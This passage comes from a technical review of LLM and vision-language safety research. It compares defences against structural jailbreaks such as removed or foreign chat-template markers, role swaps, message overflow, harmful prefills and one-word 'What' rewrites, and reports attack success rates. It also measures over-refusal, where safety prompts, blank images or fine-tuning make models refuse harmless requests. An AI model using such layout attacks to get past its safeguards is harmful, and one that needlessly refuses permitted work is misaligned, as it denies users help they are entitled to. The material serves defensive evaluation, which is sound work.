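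The judge might also have scored replies to images differently from replies to text. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the stored replies from the ten-category test, the increases were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points, close to the original figures. Compared with human labels from a related experiment, GPT-5-mini over-reported refusals by 3.8 points more for image inputs than for text, with an uncertainty range of −8.3 to 15.9 points. Judge error therefore cannot explain a 50-point increase, but it could explain a good part of a 23-point one.

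### Telling the model to ignore the image

An operator who sends the same placeholder image with every request might try to fix the problem with an instruction. The researchers tried using a system message to explain that the image was a fixed placeholder and tell the model to disregard it.

| Model | Text only | Blank canvas | Canvas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 64% | 52% |
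| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 14% | 47% |

The instruction removed only about a quarter of the increase in refusals on the first three models. It tripled refusals on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the canvas had not affected.

To find out why, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without an image and built up the system message in steps. With no system message, the model refused 14% of borderline requests. Telling it to respond to the text of the request raised the refusal rate to 24%. Adding a sentence saying that any attached file was an uninformative placeholder raised the rate to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" in that sentence left it almost unchanged, at 39%.

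*The Uncontrolled Variable* interprets this as a response to the claim that an attachment exists. That may be right, but the model could also be reacting to how strange the sentence is when nothing is attached, and the experiment has no control with an equally strange sentence about something else. There is stronger evidence that a harmless system message can raise this model's refusals by 25 points, so an operator who adds one to reduce refusals should measure its effect first.

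### What the extra refusals prevent

A model that refuses more readily should also answer fewer harmful requests. The researchers tested this on OR-Bench's harmful requests, which its creators built the same way as the borderline set. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each of the ten models, as scored by a judge model.

| Model | ASR, text only | ASR, blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% |
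| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% | 76% |

On the three hosted models that refused more harmless requests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 5 to 18 points. The drop was statistically significant for Claude and Flash-Lite, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for GPT-4o-mini. The same canvas made Pixtral and LLaVA much less safe. LLaVA's result is consistent with the large rise in ASR that Shayegani and colleagues found when they gave it a photograph. An attached image can therefore raise or lower refusals, depending on the model.

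Qwen3-VL-8B answered so few harmful requests without the canvas that any reduction would have been small. To make an effect easier to detect, the researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench, first in plain words and then disguised by three published jailbreak methods. The canvas lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 17% to 7% for plain requests and from 52% to 40% for requests rewritten as set theory. It made little difference for requests written as formal logic. For requests disguised as code, the ASR rose from 63% to 73%, just short of statistical significance. In the ten plain cases that changed, the model had originally begun with a refusal and then given the harmful answer, but with the canvas it kept refusing.

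Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Suppose it is k times worse, and a share π of requests is harmful. The image breaks even when

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δ_benign / Δ_harmful)

Here Δ_benign is the rise in needless refusals and Δ_harmful is the fall in harmful answers. For Claude, the second fraction is 51 / 18, or about 2.8. If 10% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer has to be at least 26 times as bad as a needless refusal for the image to be worth it. If 1% are harmful, it has to be at least 280 times as bad.

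These numbers make the image look worse than it would in most products, because the formula applies the increase in refusals of borderline requests to all harmless traffic. Most everyday requests are closer to the neutral set, where Claude's refusals did not change. π is better read as the share of harmful requests among sensitive requests, which is probably much higher than their share of all traffic.

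The researchers also argue that the drop in harmful answers is decoupled from the rise in refusals of borderline requests, because the drop is smaller on safer models and the rise is not. The hosted models are weak evidence for this, since only three of them show the effect and the one with the largest drop also has the largest rise. Qwen3-VL-8B is a better example, because it refused 29 points more borderline requests even though it had almost no harmful answers to prevent.

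### Whether an attachment is a reasonable warning sign

This behaviour would be sensible if people attached images more often to risky requests than to harmless ones, since an image would then be a reason for more care. The researchers did not have the data on real traffic needed to test this, and they do not claim that the correlation is absent.

On several models, the effect of an image with no information about the request varied from image to image. Flash-Lite refused more with a black canvas than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused more as the canvas grew. If a model had learned only that attachments are risky, all such images should have the same effect. Stating in the system message that the image meant nothing did not change the models' behavior much.

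The results for colour and size are the strongest evidence against the defence, because it is hard to see why a black rectangle should be riskier than a white one. The results for captions and drawings are weaker evidence, since a model could have learned, perhaps correctly, that pictures with something in them are riskier than empty ones.

The models may still have picked up a real correlation and applied it crudely, but this evidence suggests that nobody set the size of the effect deliberately. The effect also doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), plain text was among the input forms that drew the most refusals of harmless requests.

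### Rewording a safety classifier's prompt

Many products also use a vision-language model to screen content before it reaches users or another model. The operator writes a prompt asking whether the content is safe, reads the probability the model assigns to "unsafe", and blocks anything above a threshold. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tests how much this probability depends on the operator's wording. Rewording the instructions isn't strictly a structural change, but it shouldn't change the decision, because the content under review stays the same.

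They wrote 15 prompts that all ask for the same decision, with U for unsafe or S for safe as the first token of the reply. Five allow only the label, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow an explanation in a set format. The score comes from the model's raw outputs for the two labels, ℓ_U and ℓ_S:

p_U = exp(ℓ_U) / (exp(ℓ_U) + exp(ℓ_S))

They ran seven open models on two benchmarks, UnsafeBench (images) and HoliSafe-Bench (images paired with text). Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the scores for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 over the 15 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A spread this large can easily move an input's score across a threshold.

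To see how this affected decisions, Weng and colleagues sorted the inputs by how much their scores varied. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, all 15 prompts agreed on the most stable tenth of inputs, and 14.6% of the decisions were wrong. On the least stable tenth, an average of 38.2% of the prompts disagreed with the majority, and 52.9% of the decisions were wrong, which is no better than chance. The other combinations of model and benchmark showed the same pattern. Unstable scores do not necessarily cause the mistakes, since an input that is hard to judge would produce both.

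The prompt's phrasing mattered more than the reply format it permitted. Differences between prompts that permitted the same format accounted for 87% of the variance.

The scores were also overconfident. For a typical prompt, the model's average confidence in its decision was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than its accuracy. To measure the quality of the probabilities, Weng and colleagues used negative log-likelihood (NLL):

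NLL = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of "unsafe", and y is 1 if the input is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Lower loss is better. Predicting 0.99 for a safe input gives a loss of 4.6, while predicting 0.5 gives only 0.69, so a few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average. On every combination, the typical prompt did worse than a rule that always answers 0.5.

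Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower NLL than even the best single prompt on 13 of the 14 combinations, because other prompts often outweighed those that were confidently wrong. This needs no labelled data but takes 15 queries per input. Averaging three prompts typically gave 60% of the full improvement, and averaging five gave 76%.

The averaged score was still not a consistently good probability estimate across the two benchmarks. Weng and colleagues compared it with a constant equal to the share of unsafe inputs in UnsafeBench's training data. The average beat this constant for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench, but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench. Averaging mainly corrects overconfidence. It did less to improve the ranking of unsafe inputs above safe ones, where it beat the median prompt in nine of the 14 model-benchmark combinations.

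With labelled examples, an operator can instead choose one prompt and fit a correction to its scores. Weng and colleagues did this with UnsafeBench's training data and fitted a similar correction to the 15-prompt average. On new UnsafeBench inputs, the single prompt had the lower NLL for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, the corrected average was better for six of them. The single prompt takes less compute and is more accurate when the product's traffic resembles the labelled data, but the average is safer if the traffic may differ.

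Choosing a prompt by its uncorrected NLL can lead to a very poor choice. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, this method picked a prompt that ranked safe inputs above unsafe ones more often than the reverse. That prompt made many more mistakes than a typical one, but it had a better NLL because it was less confident about them.

Better probabilities did not produce a reliable threshold either. Weng and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged at most 5% of safe inputs in the UnsafeBench training data. With the uncorrected average, the false-alarm rate was 6.0% on new UnsafeBench inputs but 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench, where individual models ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%. The fitted corrections did not solve this, with rates of 17.4% for the corrected average and 19.5% for the corrected single prompt. An operator who has promised a certain false-alarm rate therefore has to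 measure it on the product's own traffic, with the exact prompt the product will run.

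## Defences tied to a fixed prompt, token or data format

Researchers usually develop and evaluate a defence with the model's own template. The results may not carry over to other layouts, because a defence can rely on the same patterns in the input as the refusals it supports. A tester needs to know which pattern a defence relies on, what happens when an attacker changes it, and whether the defence makes the model less useful to ordinary users.

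### Safety reminders and altered decoding

Self-Reminder is a defence that only adds text to the prompt. The operator adds a sentence at the start of the conversation telling the model to be responsible, and another after the user's request repeating the point. SafeDecoding changes how the software picks tokens. It shifts the model's probabilities towards those of an expert, a second copy of the model with extra safety fine-tuning. By default it does this only for the first two tokens of the reply, where a refusal normally begins.

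Jiang and colleagues tested both defences on the text-only model Vicuna, which had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) of the open models they tested. Each table cell shows the ASR measured by string matching, then by the judge model.

| Change to the prompt | No defence | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% / 3.7% | 5.4% / 5.8% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| All markers removed | 90.6% / 40.4% | 23.3% / 16.3% | 75.4% / 55.0% |
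| ChatML template | 52.3% / 37.9% | 3.8% / 2.7% | 5.0% / 3.3% |
| Overflow, same words | 98.5% / 89.4% | 78.8% / 63.3% | 96.2% / 90.0% |
| Overflow, restated request | 90.4% / 88.5% | 70.4% / 86.2% | 56.3% / 83.7% |

Both defences restored most refusals under the foreign template. Self-Reminder also helped a good deal when the prompt had no markers, probably because its reminders are ordinary words that the model can read in any layout.

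Neither SafeDecoding nor the reminder gave much protection against an overflow. Both rely on the model generating its own opening words. When the overflow supplies a compliant opening instead, SafeDecoding adjusts the two tokens after it, and the reminder has to stop an answer that has already started.

String matching overstates the protection. When the overflow restated the request, SafeDecoding lowered the ASR by 34 points under string matching but by only 5 under the judge. At least 27% of the replies must have contained a refusal phrase and still been judged harmful. When the markers were removed, SafeDecoding raised the judge's ASR from 40.4% to 55.0%, apparently by turning some replies that had been neither refusals nor harmful into real answers.

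Self-Reminder also lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation scored out of ten, from 6.28 to 6.07, and SafeDecoding lowered it to 5.93. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss, but they compare single scores and do not report how often either defence makes Vicuna refuse harmless requests. Of the defences they tested, only adversarial training greatly reduced how often overflows succeeded.

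### What a cautious prompt costs on visual questions

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, measured how a safety prompt affects three open vision-language models' use of images, which MT-Bench cannot test because it contains none. They asked each question twice with the same image and decoding settings, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a prompt that told the model to be safe and cautious and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

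The evaluation used 2,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks. VQAv2 has open-ended questions about photographs, GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations, and POPE has questions about whether a given object is in the picture. The table shows how often each model abstained under the ordinary instruction, then under the cautious one.

| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
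| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

Some of these abstentions are reasonable. When asked where the animals in a photograph live, Qwen3-VL answered "In the zoo" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one, which is arguably the better answer. The 56% on POPE is probably too high, because the scoring counts any reply containing "not visible" as an abstention. For example, when a POPE question asked about a car, Qwen3-VL changed its answer from "No" to "Not visible", which means almost the same thing. But the cautious prompt does suppress some useful answers, since the model also replied "Not visible" about a fork it had previously said was there.

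Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still see the answer when they abstain. To test this, they blurred each image heavily and calculated

V_l = z_l(clear image) − z_l(blurred image)

Here z_l is the score that layer l gives to the first token of the model's original reply. V_l stayed well above zero for abstentions, so the image was still affecting the output. However, the first token of an abstention begins a phrase such as "Not visible", so the test shows that the image influences the decision to abstain, but not that the model could have answered correctly.

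In a second, more informative experiment, they calculated the difference between the model's average internal states when it abstained and when it answered, then subtracted that difference from its states as it replied. On VQAv2, this lowered Qwen3-VL's abstentions from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong answers from 5% to 10%. Most of the recovered answers were therefore right, as their argument predicts. On POPE, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to about a third, so the extra answers were no more accurate than guesses at yes-or-no questions.

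The cautious prompt is about missing evidence and does not mention harm, so these drawbacks may not apply to Self-Reminder. There is still good reason to test models on harmless visual questions before and after adding any safety text, especially since an instruction to ignore the image tripled Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of borderline requests.

### Reinserting the assistant header

Since models refuse mainly at the start of a reply, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, try to recreate that starting point in the middle. They use the assistant header, the template tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. In the earlier notation the header is e ⊕ b ⊕ r2 for most models. After the model has written d tokens of its reply, y₁ to y_d, the software checks the input

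x ⊕ y₁ … y_d ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r2

The version that needs no training, called rethinking, works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary branch of the reply. It reuses the model's stored computations, so it does not have to process the conversation again.
2. It adds the assistant header to this branch.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens after the header.
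4. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original reply.

The other version replaces the 20 tokens with a linear probe. The software runs the model once on the inserted header, reads the model's internal state at one of the header's tokens, and stops the reply if the probe classifies that state as harmful.

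Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on about 30,000 conversations, with states taken every 25 tokens. On validation data, probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate and clearly better than probes at the last ordinary token of the reply. The header states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of a reply and separated as the model wrote more, so the method may need part of a harmful answer before it can detect the harm. Inserting only the word "assistant" worked far better than inserting a line break, which fits the earlier evidence that template tokens carry refusal signals.

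Zhang and colleagues' main test, which they call a deep prefill, starts each reply with up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. With a 500-token prefill and no defence, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains models to refuse partway through a reply, raised this to 58.1%. Rethinking raised it to 90.8%, and the probe raised it to 100%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after only 100 tokens. Adding an assistant turn, which needs no access to the model's internal states, raised its refusal rate to at least 90% at every length tested.

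The prefill results may overstate the probe's performance. The probe's harmful training examples and the prefills both came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. Ordinary jailbreaks are a better test, because the target model writes the harmful text itself. The table gives the average ASR of four published jailbreaks on 50 AdvBench requests. It also includes Self-Defense, which asks the model whether its own reply was harmful, and Granite Guardian, a separate safety model from IBM.

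| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | Self-Defense | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

The probe worked well on all five models, although the paper's claim of an average ASR below 3% does not hold for Qwen2.5. On JailbreakBench, the probe's average ASR ranged from 3.5% to 8.0%. Rethinking was much less reliable because it depends on how readily the model refuses after its header. Self-Defense, which asks the model about its reply, worked better than rethinking on four of the five models. On Gemma-2-9B, however, it refused 20.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 6.2% for rethinking.

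The probe flagged only 0.4% of XSTest requests. Gemma refused 14.0% without any defence, so the 0.4% seems to include only the probe's own flags, and users would still see the model's ordinary refusals. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while an external safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a reply of 10,000 tokens.

Further training of the model can weaken the probe. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still detected more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2-9B. But the attack success rate on AdvBench of AutoDAN, a jailbreak that generates readable prompts, rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. An operator who updates the model should test the probe again with both jailbreaks and prefills.

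Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only on text, against prefills, jailbreaks and fine-tuning. None of these attacks replaces the template, swaps the roles or moves an image, so the results do not show that the defence works on a multimodal model when the prompt layout changes.

Rethinking might help against these attacks. If an attacker removed the markers, the software would put the assistant header back. If the attacker swapped the roles, the inserted header would end the user's turn and begin an assistant turn, which is the normal order. The probe's performance is harder to predict because it was trained to classify states produced by the standard layout. Shayegani and colleagues found that altered layouts shift the model's states away from refusal. Such a shift could make the probe miss a harmful reply.

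Like the tokenizer option that splits forged markers, the method works only where the operator controls the server, because anyone who runs the weights themselves can switch it off. It would be most useful against structural changes on a self-hosted server that accepts completion requests.

### Opening words as a safety signal

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on refusal examples can also make it depend on format, even when every example uses the standard template. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a source of this dependence in VLGuard, a public dataset of images paired with safe and unsafe requests. More than 80% of the safe requests, which are paired with answers, begin with "what". Every request that begins with "share" is unsafe and paired with a refusal. A model can therefore do well on this data partly by relying on the first word of the request.

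To test whether models had learned this shortcut, Chen and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They call the first rewrite a one-word attack, though the rest of the sentence often has to change too. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after two kinds of fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety dataset. Mixed fine-tuning combines the safety data with the model's general training data, and post-hoc fine-tuning uses the safety data after general training.

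| Model | Harmful, original | "What", one rewrite | "What", three rewrites | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.25% | 74.43% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 24.66% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 0.23% | 25.34% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |

The first three numeric columns give the attack success rate (ASR). With three rewrites, an attack counts as successful if any of them works, which raises the ASR even for the model without safety training. Repeated attempts cannot explain the whole effect, because rewrites that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective against the mixed model. With more rewrites, that model's ASR approached 90%.

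A single rewrite beginning with "Share" made both fine-tuned models refuse over 90% of harmless requests, while the original model's refusal rate did not change.

A separate test by Chen and colleagues supports the explanation. They replaced individual words with a blank token and measured the probability of refusal. Hiding "What" in harmful requests made refusal more likely, and hiding "Share" in harmless ones made it less likely.

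The effect of a word also depends on the training data. "What" made one model comply, but it had the opposite effect on a version of LLaVA trained on SPA-VL, a different safety dataset in which "what" is very common. Rewriting harmless requests to begin with "What" raised that model's refusals from about 39% to 79%. A single rewrite using "Please", which is rare in that dataset, raised the ASR on harmful requests from about 12% to nearly 30%.

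The figures for harmful requests are less certain than the refusal rates for harmless ones because of the scoring. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether each reply that was not a refusal was a relevant, detailed and well-written answer, and Chen and colleagues counted every relevant answer as unsafe. A responsible answer that met this standard would therefore count as a successful attack.

Standard robustness tests would have missed the weakness. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the images changed the one-word attack's ASR on the mixed model by less than one percentage point. A suffix computed with GCG succeeded in 5.54% of cases, compared with 54.98% for the three "What" rewrites. However, this was a weak version of GCG, because Chen and colleagues computed the suffix for one request on the original model and reused it for the other requests.

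These rewrites are not structural changes, because they alter the wording inside the message m but keep its markers and image placeholder. They are still relevant to what models learn from safety fine-tuning. Much of the low ASR on the original requests depended on a feature that a harmless request could share, so it was weaker evidence that the models recognised harm than it seemed.

In VLGuard, the opening word varies and helps predict the correct reply, so training encourages the model to use it. If every example has the same layout, however, the layout predicts nothing, and the model doesn't learn from training how to behave when it changes. Edelman and colleagues' small network has the same gap for imitation markers. Balancing the opening words in VLGuard would remove the shortcut, but it would not teach the model to refuse in a new layout.

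### Unlearning instead of learning to refuse

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful content without giving it refusals to copy. Training minimises

ℓ_u + γℓ_r

where ℓ_u is the loss on unsafe examples, ℓ_r is a loss that preserves ordinary abilities, and γ sets the balance between them. They tried two forms of ℓ_u. Representation misdirection (RMU) averages the following over unsafe examples x:

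‖M(x) − c·v‖²

Here M(x) is the model's internal state in a few early layers, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. Minimising the distance makes the model's representation of unsafe content meaningless. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead lowers the probability the model assigns to unsafe content, compared with the original model.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, three rewrites beginning with "What" raised the attack success rate from 1.29% to 10.18% after RMU and from 2.49% to 12.92% after NPO. Beginning harmless requests with "Share" raised the refusal rate from 1.25% to 7.56% after RMU and from 2.51% to 11.69% after NPO. The opening word still affected both rates, but much less than after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Accuracy on VQAv2, a measure of general ability, fell slightly, from 78.53% to 77.04% with RMU and 77.34% with NPO.

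A larger drawback is that the models often respond to harmful requests with irrelevant answers instead of refusals. The model trained with RMU refused only 4.75% of the original harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. The model trained with NPO gave refusals and irrelevant answers in roughly equal numbers. Developers who need a product to explain why it will not help, or to direct users to support, would still need a way to produce proper refusals.

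This also makes the choice of scoring method critical. String matching would give the RMU model an attack success rate of about 95% on the original requests, while Chen and colleagues' method gives 1.29%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement required unlearning, because Chen and colleagues did not include a model trained to refuse using data in which safe and unsafe requests had the same mix of opening words. Such training might have weakened the shortcut while keeping clear refusals. They tested only LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether unlearning still works when the roles or the image's position change.

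## Adversarial training on structural changes

Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on inputs with altered layouts, paired with the replies it should give, to train it to refuse outside the standard layout. Shayegani and colleagues tried this against Role-Modality Attacks, and Jiang and colleagues against template changes on the text-only model Vicuna. In both studies, the training sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on most of the layouts tested.

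A developer cannot train on every layout an attacker might use, so adversarial training is much more valuable if it also protects against held-out changes (kinds of structural change that appear in testing but never in training). Neither experiment settles whether it does, and related results from text-only models suggest that the protection can be narrow.

### Training on all eight layouts

Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision on requests arranged in the same eight layouts as their attacks. Every harmful request had a refusal as its target, and every harmless request had a normal answer. The objective is the usual language-modelling loss, which in outline is

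L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(refusal | A(x)) − Σ log p_θ(answer | A(z))

Here θ is the set of weights being trained, x is a harmful request, z is a harmless one, and A puts a request into one of the eight layouts. The sums run over all requests and layouts. Lowering L makes refusals more likely for harmful requests and normal answers more likely for harmless ones, whatever the layout.

The harmless half of the data matters as much as the harmful half, because if unusual layouts appeared only with harmful requests, a model could learn to refuse anything in an unusual layout. When both kinds of request appear in all eight layouts, only the content predicts the right reply.

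The fine-tuning method was QLoRA, a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, that adjust it:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

The matrix A is unrelated to the layout A in the loss. The rank r limits how complicated the adjustment can be, and α sets its scale. Shayegani and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32 examples. They adjusted only the language model, not the image encoder or projector, so the image vectors stayed the same and any gain came from how the language model used them. They trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. In preliminary runs, more epochs led to overfitting.

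The table shows the average ASR before and after training with the firearms photograph. The averages cover the seven altered layouts but not the text-only prompt with normal roles. They combine string matching with the judge's verdicts, so the last two columns show the two methods separately.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | After, string matching | After, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, AdvBench | 21.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
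| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | 75.04% | 2.60% | 0.30% | 4.89% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, AdvBench | 47.38% | 2.31% | 1.18% | 3.43% |
| Qwen2-VL, HarmBench | 31.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | 74.07% | 5.89% | 2.64% | 9.14% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, HarmBench | 49.79% | 5.36% | 3.64% | 7.07% |

These are large improvements, and the photograph of flowers gave similar results. But LLaVA and Phi look somewhat safer in the combined averages than in the judge's scores alone. On ordinary text-only prompts from AdvBench, LLaVA's ASR after training was 0.00% by string matching and 4.23% by the judge. All 520 replies must have contained a refusal phrase, yet the judge flagged 22 as harmful. Some may have refused and then supplied the content anyway, or the judge may have been wrong.

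For Phi, the judge and string matching also disagree in the layout that ordinary users are most likely to send, with normal roles and the image in its default position. After training, the judge's ASR rose from 1.35% to 3.46% on AdvBench and from 2.00% to 6.00% on HarmBench. It also rose on both benchmarks with the flowers, whereas string matching shows a fall in all four cases. Each rise is small enough to be noise in the judge, but the ASR rose in all four cases, which is a good reason to read the replies before concluding that training did no harm in this layout.

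The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work on any server that runs the model. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2. Adversarial training is therefore most useful against people who can change the prompt but not the model.

### What the eight layouts leave open

Shayegani and colleagues conclude that the trained models attend only to the content of the request. The results are consistent with this, but all eight layouts in the test were also in the training data. A model that had learned to refuse harmful requests only in those eight layouts would get the same low ASR.

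The general rule is simpler, and training on eight varied layouts should make a model more likely to learn it than training on one or two. The evidence from text-only models is less encouraging. Edelman and colleagues' training against misleading styles did not protect against imitation markers, and Lin and colleagues' training with an extra space did not protect Vicuna against punctuation marks. Both experiments trained on one kind of change at a time, so a mixture might still transfer better.

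Neither the preprint nor the conference slides test any layout outside the eight. The ICLR 2026 version has an appendix on unseen changes, but this section's assessment is based only on the preprint and the slides.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from varying the layout. LLaVA's ASR, as scored by the judge, fell from 26.73% to 4.23% even in the standard layout, which uses text-only prompts with normal roles. The extra practice at refusing must have helped by itself, and could account for part of the fall in the other seven layouts. To separate the two effects, a developer would need to train another copy on the same requests in the standard layout only.

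The preprint tests the role swap combined with GCG and other jailbreaks only on models without adversarial training. The trained model's ASR of zero against the role swap alone does not establish that it would resist a combined attack.

### Vicuna after 5 and 20 epochs

Jiang and colleagues took 60% of the requests in AdvBench, added versions altered by format mismatch and message overflow, and paired them with stock refusals. They fine-tuned Vicuna with LoRA for 5 or 20 epochs and tested it on the requests they had set aside. Each cell in the table shows the ASR by string matching, then by the judge.

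| Change to the prompt | No defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% / 3.7% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| All markers removed | 90.6% / 40.4% | 1.3% / 2.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ChatML template | 52.3% / 37.9% | 35.3% / 33.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Overflow, same words | 98.5% / 89.4% | 26.3% / 23.1% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Overflow, restated request | 90.4% / 88.5% | 5.1% / 30.8% | 5.8% / 6.4% |
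| MT-Bench score | 6.28 | 6.15 | 6.02 |

The percentages for the trained models fit a test set of 156 requests, which is 30% of AdvBench rather than the stated 40%. Each request would then account for about 0.6 percentage points, so the differences between the structural changes are far too large to come from rounding.

After 5 epochs, the model refused almost all harmful requests without markers but still answered about a third of those in ChatML. This looks like a failure to transfer from one change to another, but confirming that would require knowing which variants the training data contained, and the description gives only the two families of attack.

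A developer cannot cite this experiment as evidence for or against transfer to held-out changes without knowing whether ChatML was in the training data. If it was, 5 epochs were too few to learn it, and the zero after 20 epochs does not show how the model handles held-out changes. If ChatML was absent, the same zero is good evidence of transfer, because the model would have learned to refuse in a template it had never been trained on.

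The two scoring methods again disagree on the restated-request overflow. After 5 epochs, the figure is 5.1% by string matching, which makes it look almost solved, but 30.8% by the judge.

Further runs mixed in harmless examples from AlpacaEval, in two proportions:

| Change to the prompt | 20%, 5 epochs | 80%, 5 epochs | 80%, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
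| All markers removed | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 0.6% |
| ChatML template | 89.5% / 79.5% | 33.3% / 33.3% | 28.9% / 23.0% |
| Overflow, same words | 81.4% / 68.0% | 20.5% / 17.3% | 73.1% / 50.6% |
| Overflow, restated request | 77.6% / 73.7% | 7.0% / 19.2% | 65.4% / 66.0% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.37 | 6.36 | 5.26 |

Jiang and colleagues first define the percentages as the share of harmless examples but later treat them as the share of adversarial ones. The second meaning seems more likely, because the 80% model after 5 epochs closely resembles the one trained for 5 epochs on adversarial examples alone.

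In the first of these runs, adversarial training left Vicuna more vulnerable to ChatML than it was with no defence. The ASR rose from 52.3% to 89.5% by string matching, and more than doubled by the judge's measure. In the same run, removing the markers succeeded in only 0.6% of cases. Training nearly eliminated successful marker-removal attacks in all five models, but solved the ChatML attack in only one. The training data may have contained prompts without markers but no ChatML. Refusals in ChatML may also be harder to learn, since a ChatML prompt looks like a normal conversation.

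A developer who tested only marker removal would have concluded that all five models were robust. Training for longer did not always help. Going from 5 to 20 epochs made the fixed overflow attack fail almost every time when the data contained only adversarial examples, but raised its ASR from 20.5% to 73.1% in the 80% mixture. Each setting seems to be a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and every retrained model needs to be tested separately.

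The main Vicuna experiment also paired altered layouts only with refusals, never with answers to harmless requests, so the model could have reached a zero ASR by refusing anything in an unusual layout. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often it refused harmless requests in those layouts, and an MT-Bench score in the normal template would not measure this. Blanket refusal might be acceptable in a product where only attacks use unusual layouts, but it would be a serious fault in one where some client programs put the image before the text and others put it after.

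### Two opposed conclusions about the cost

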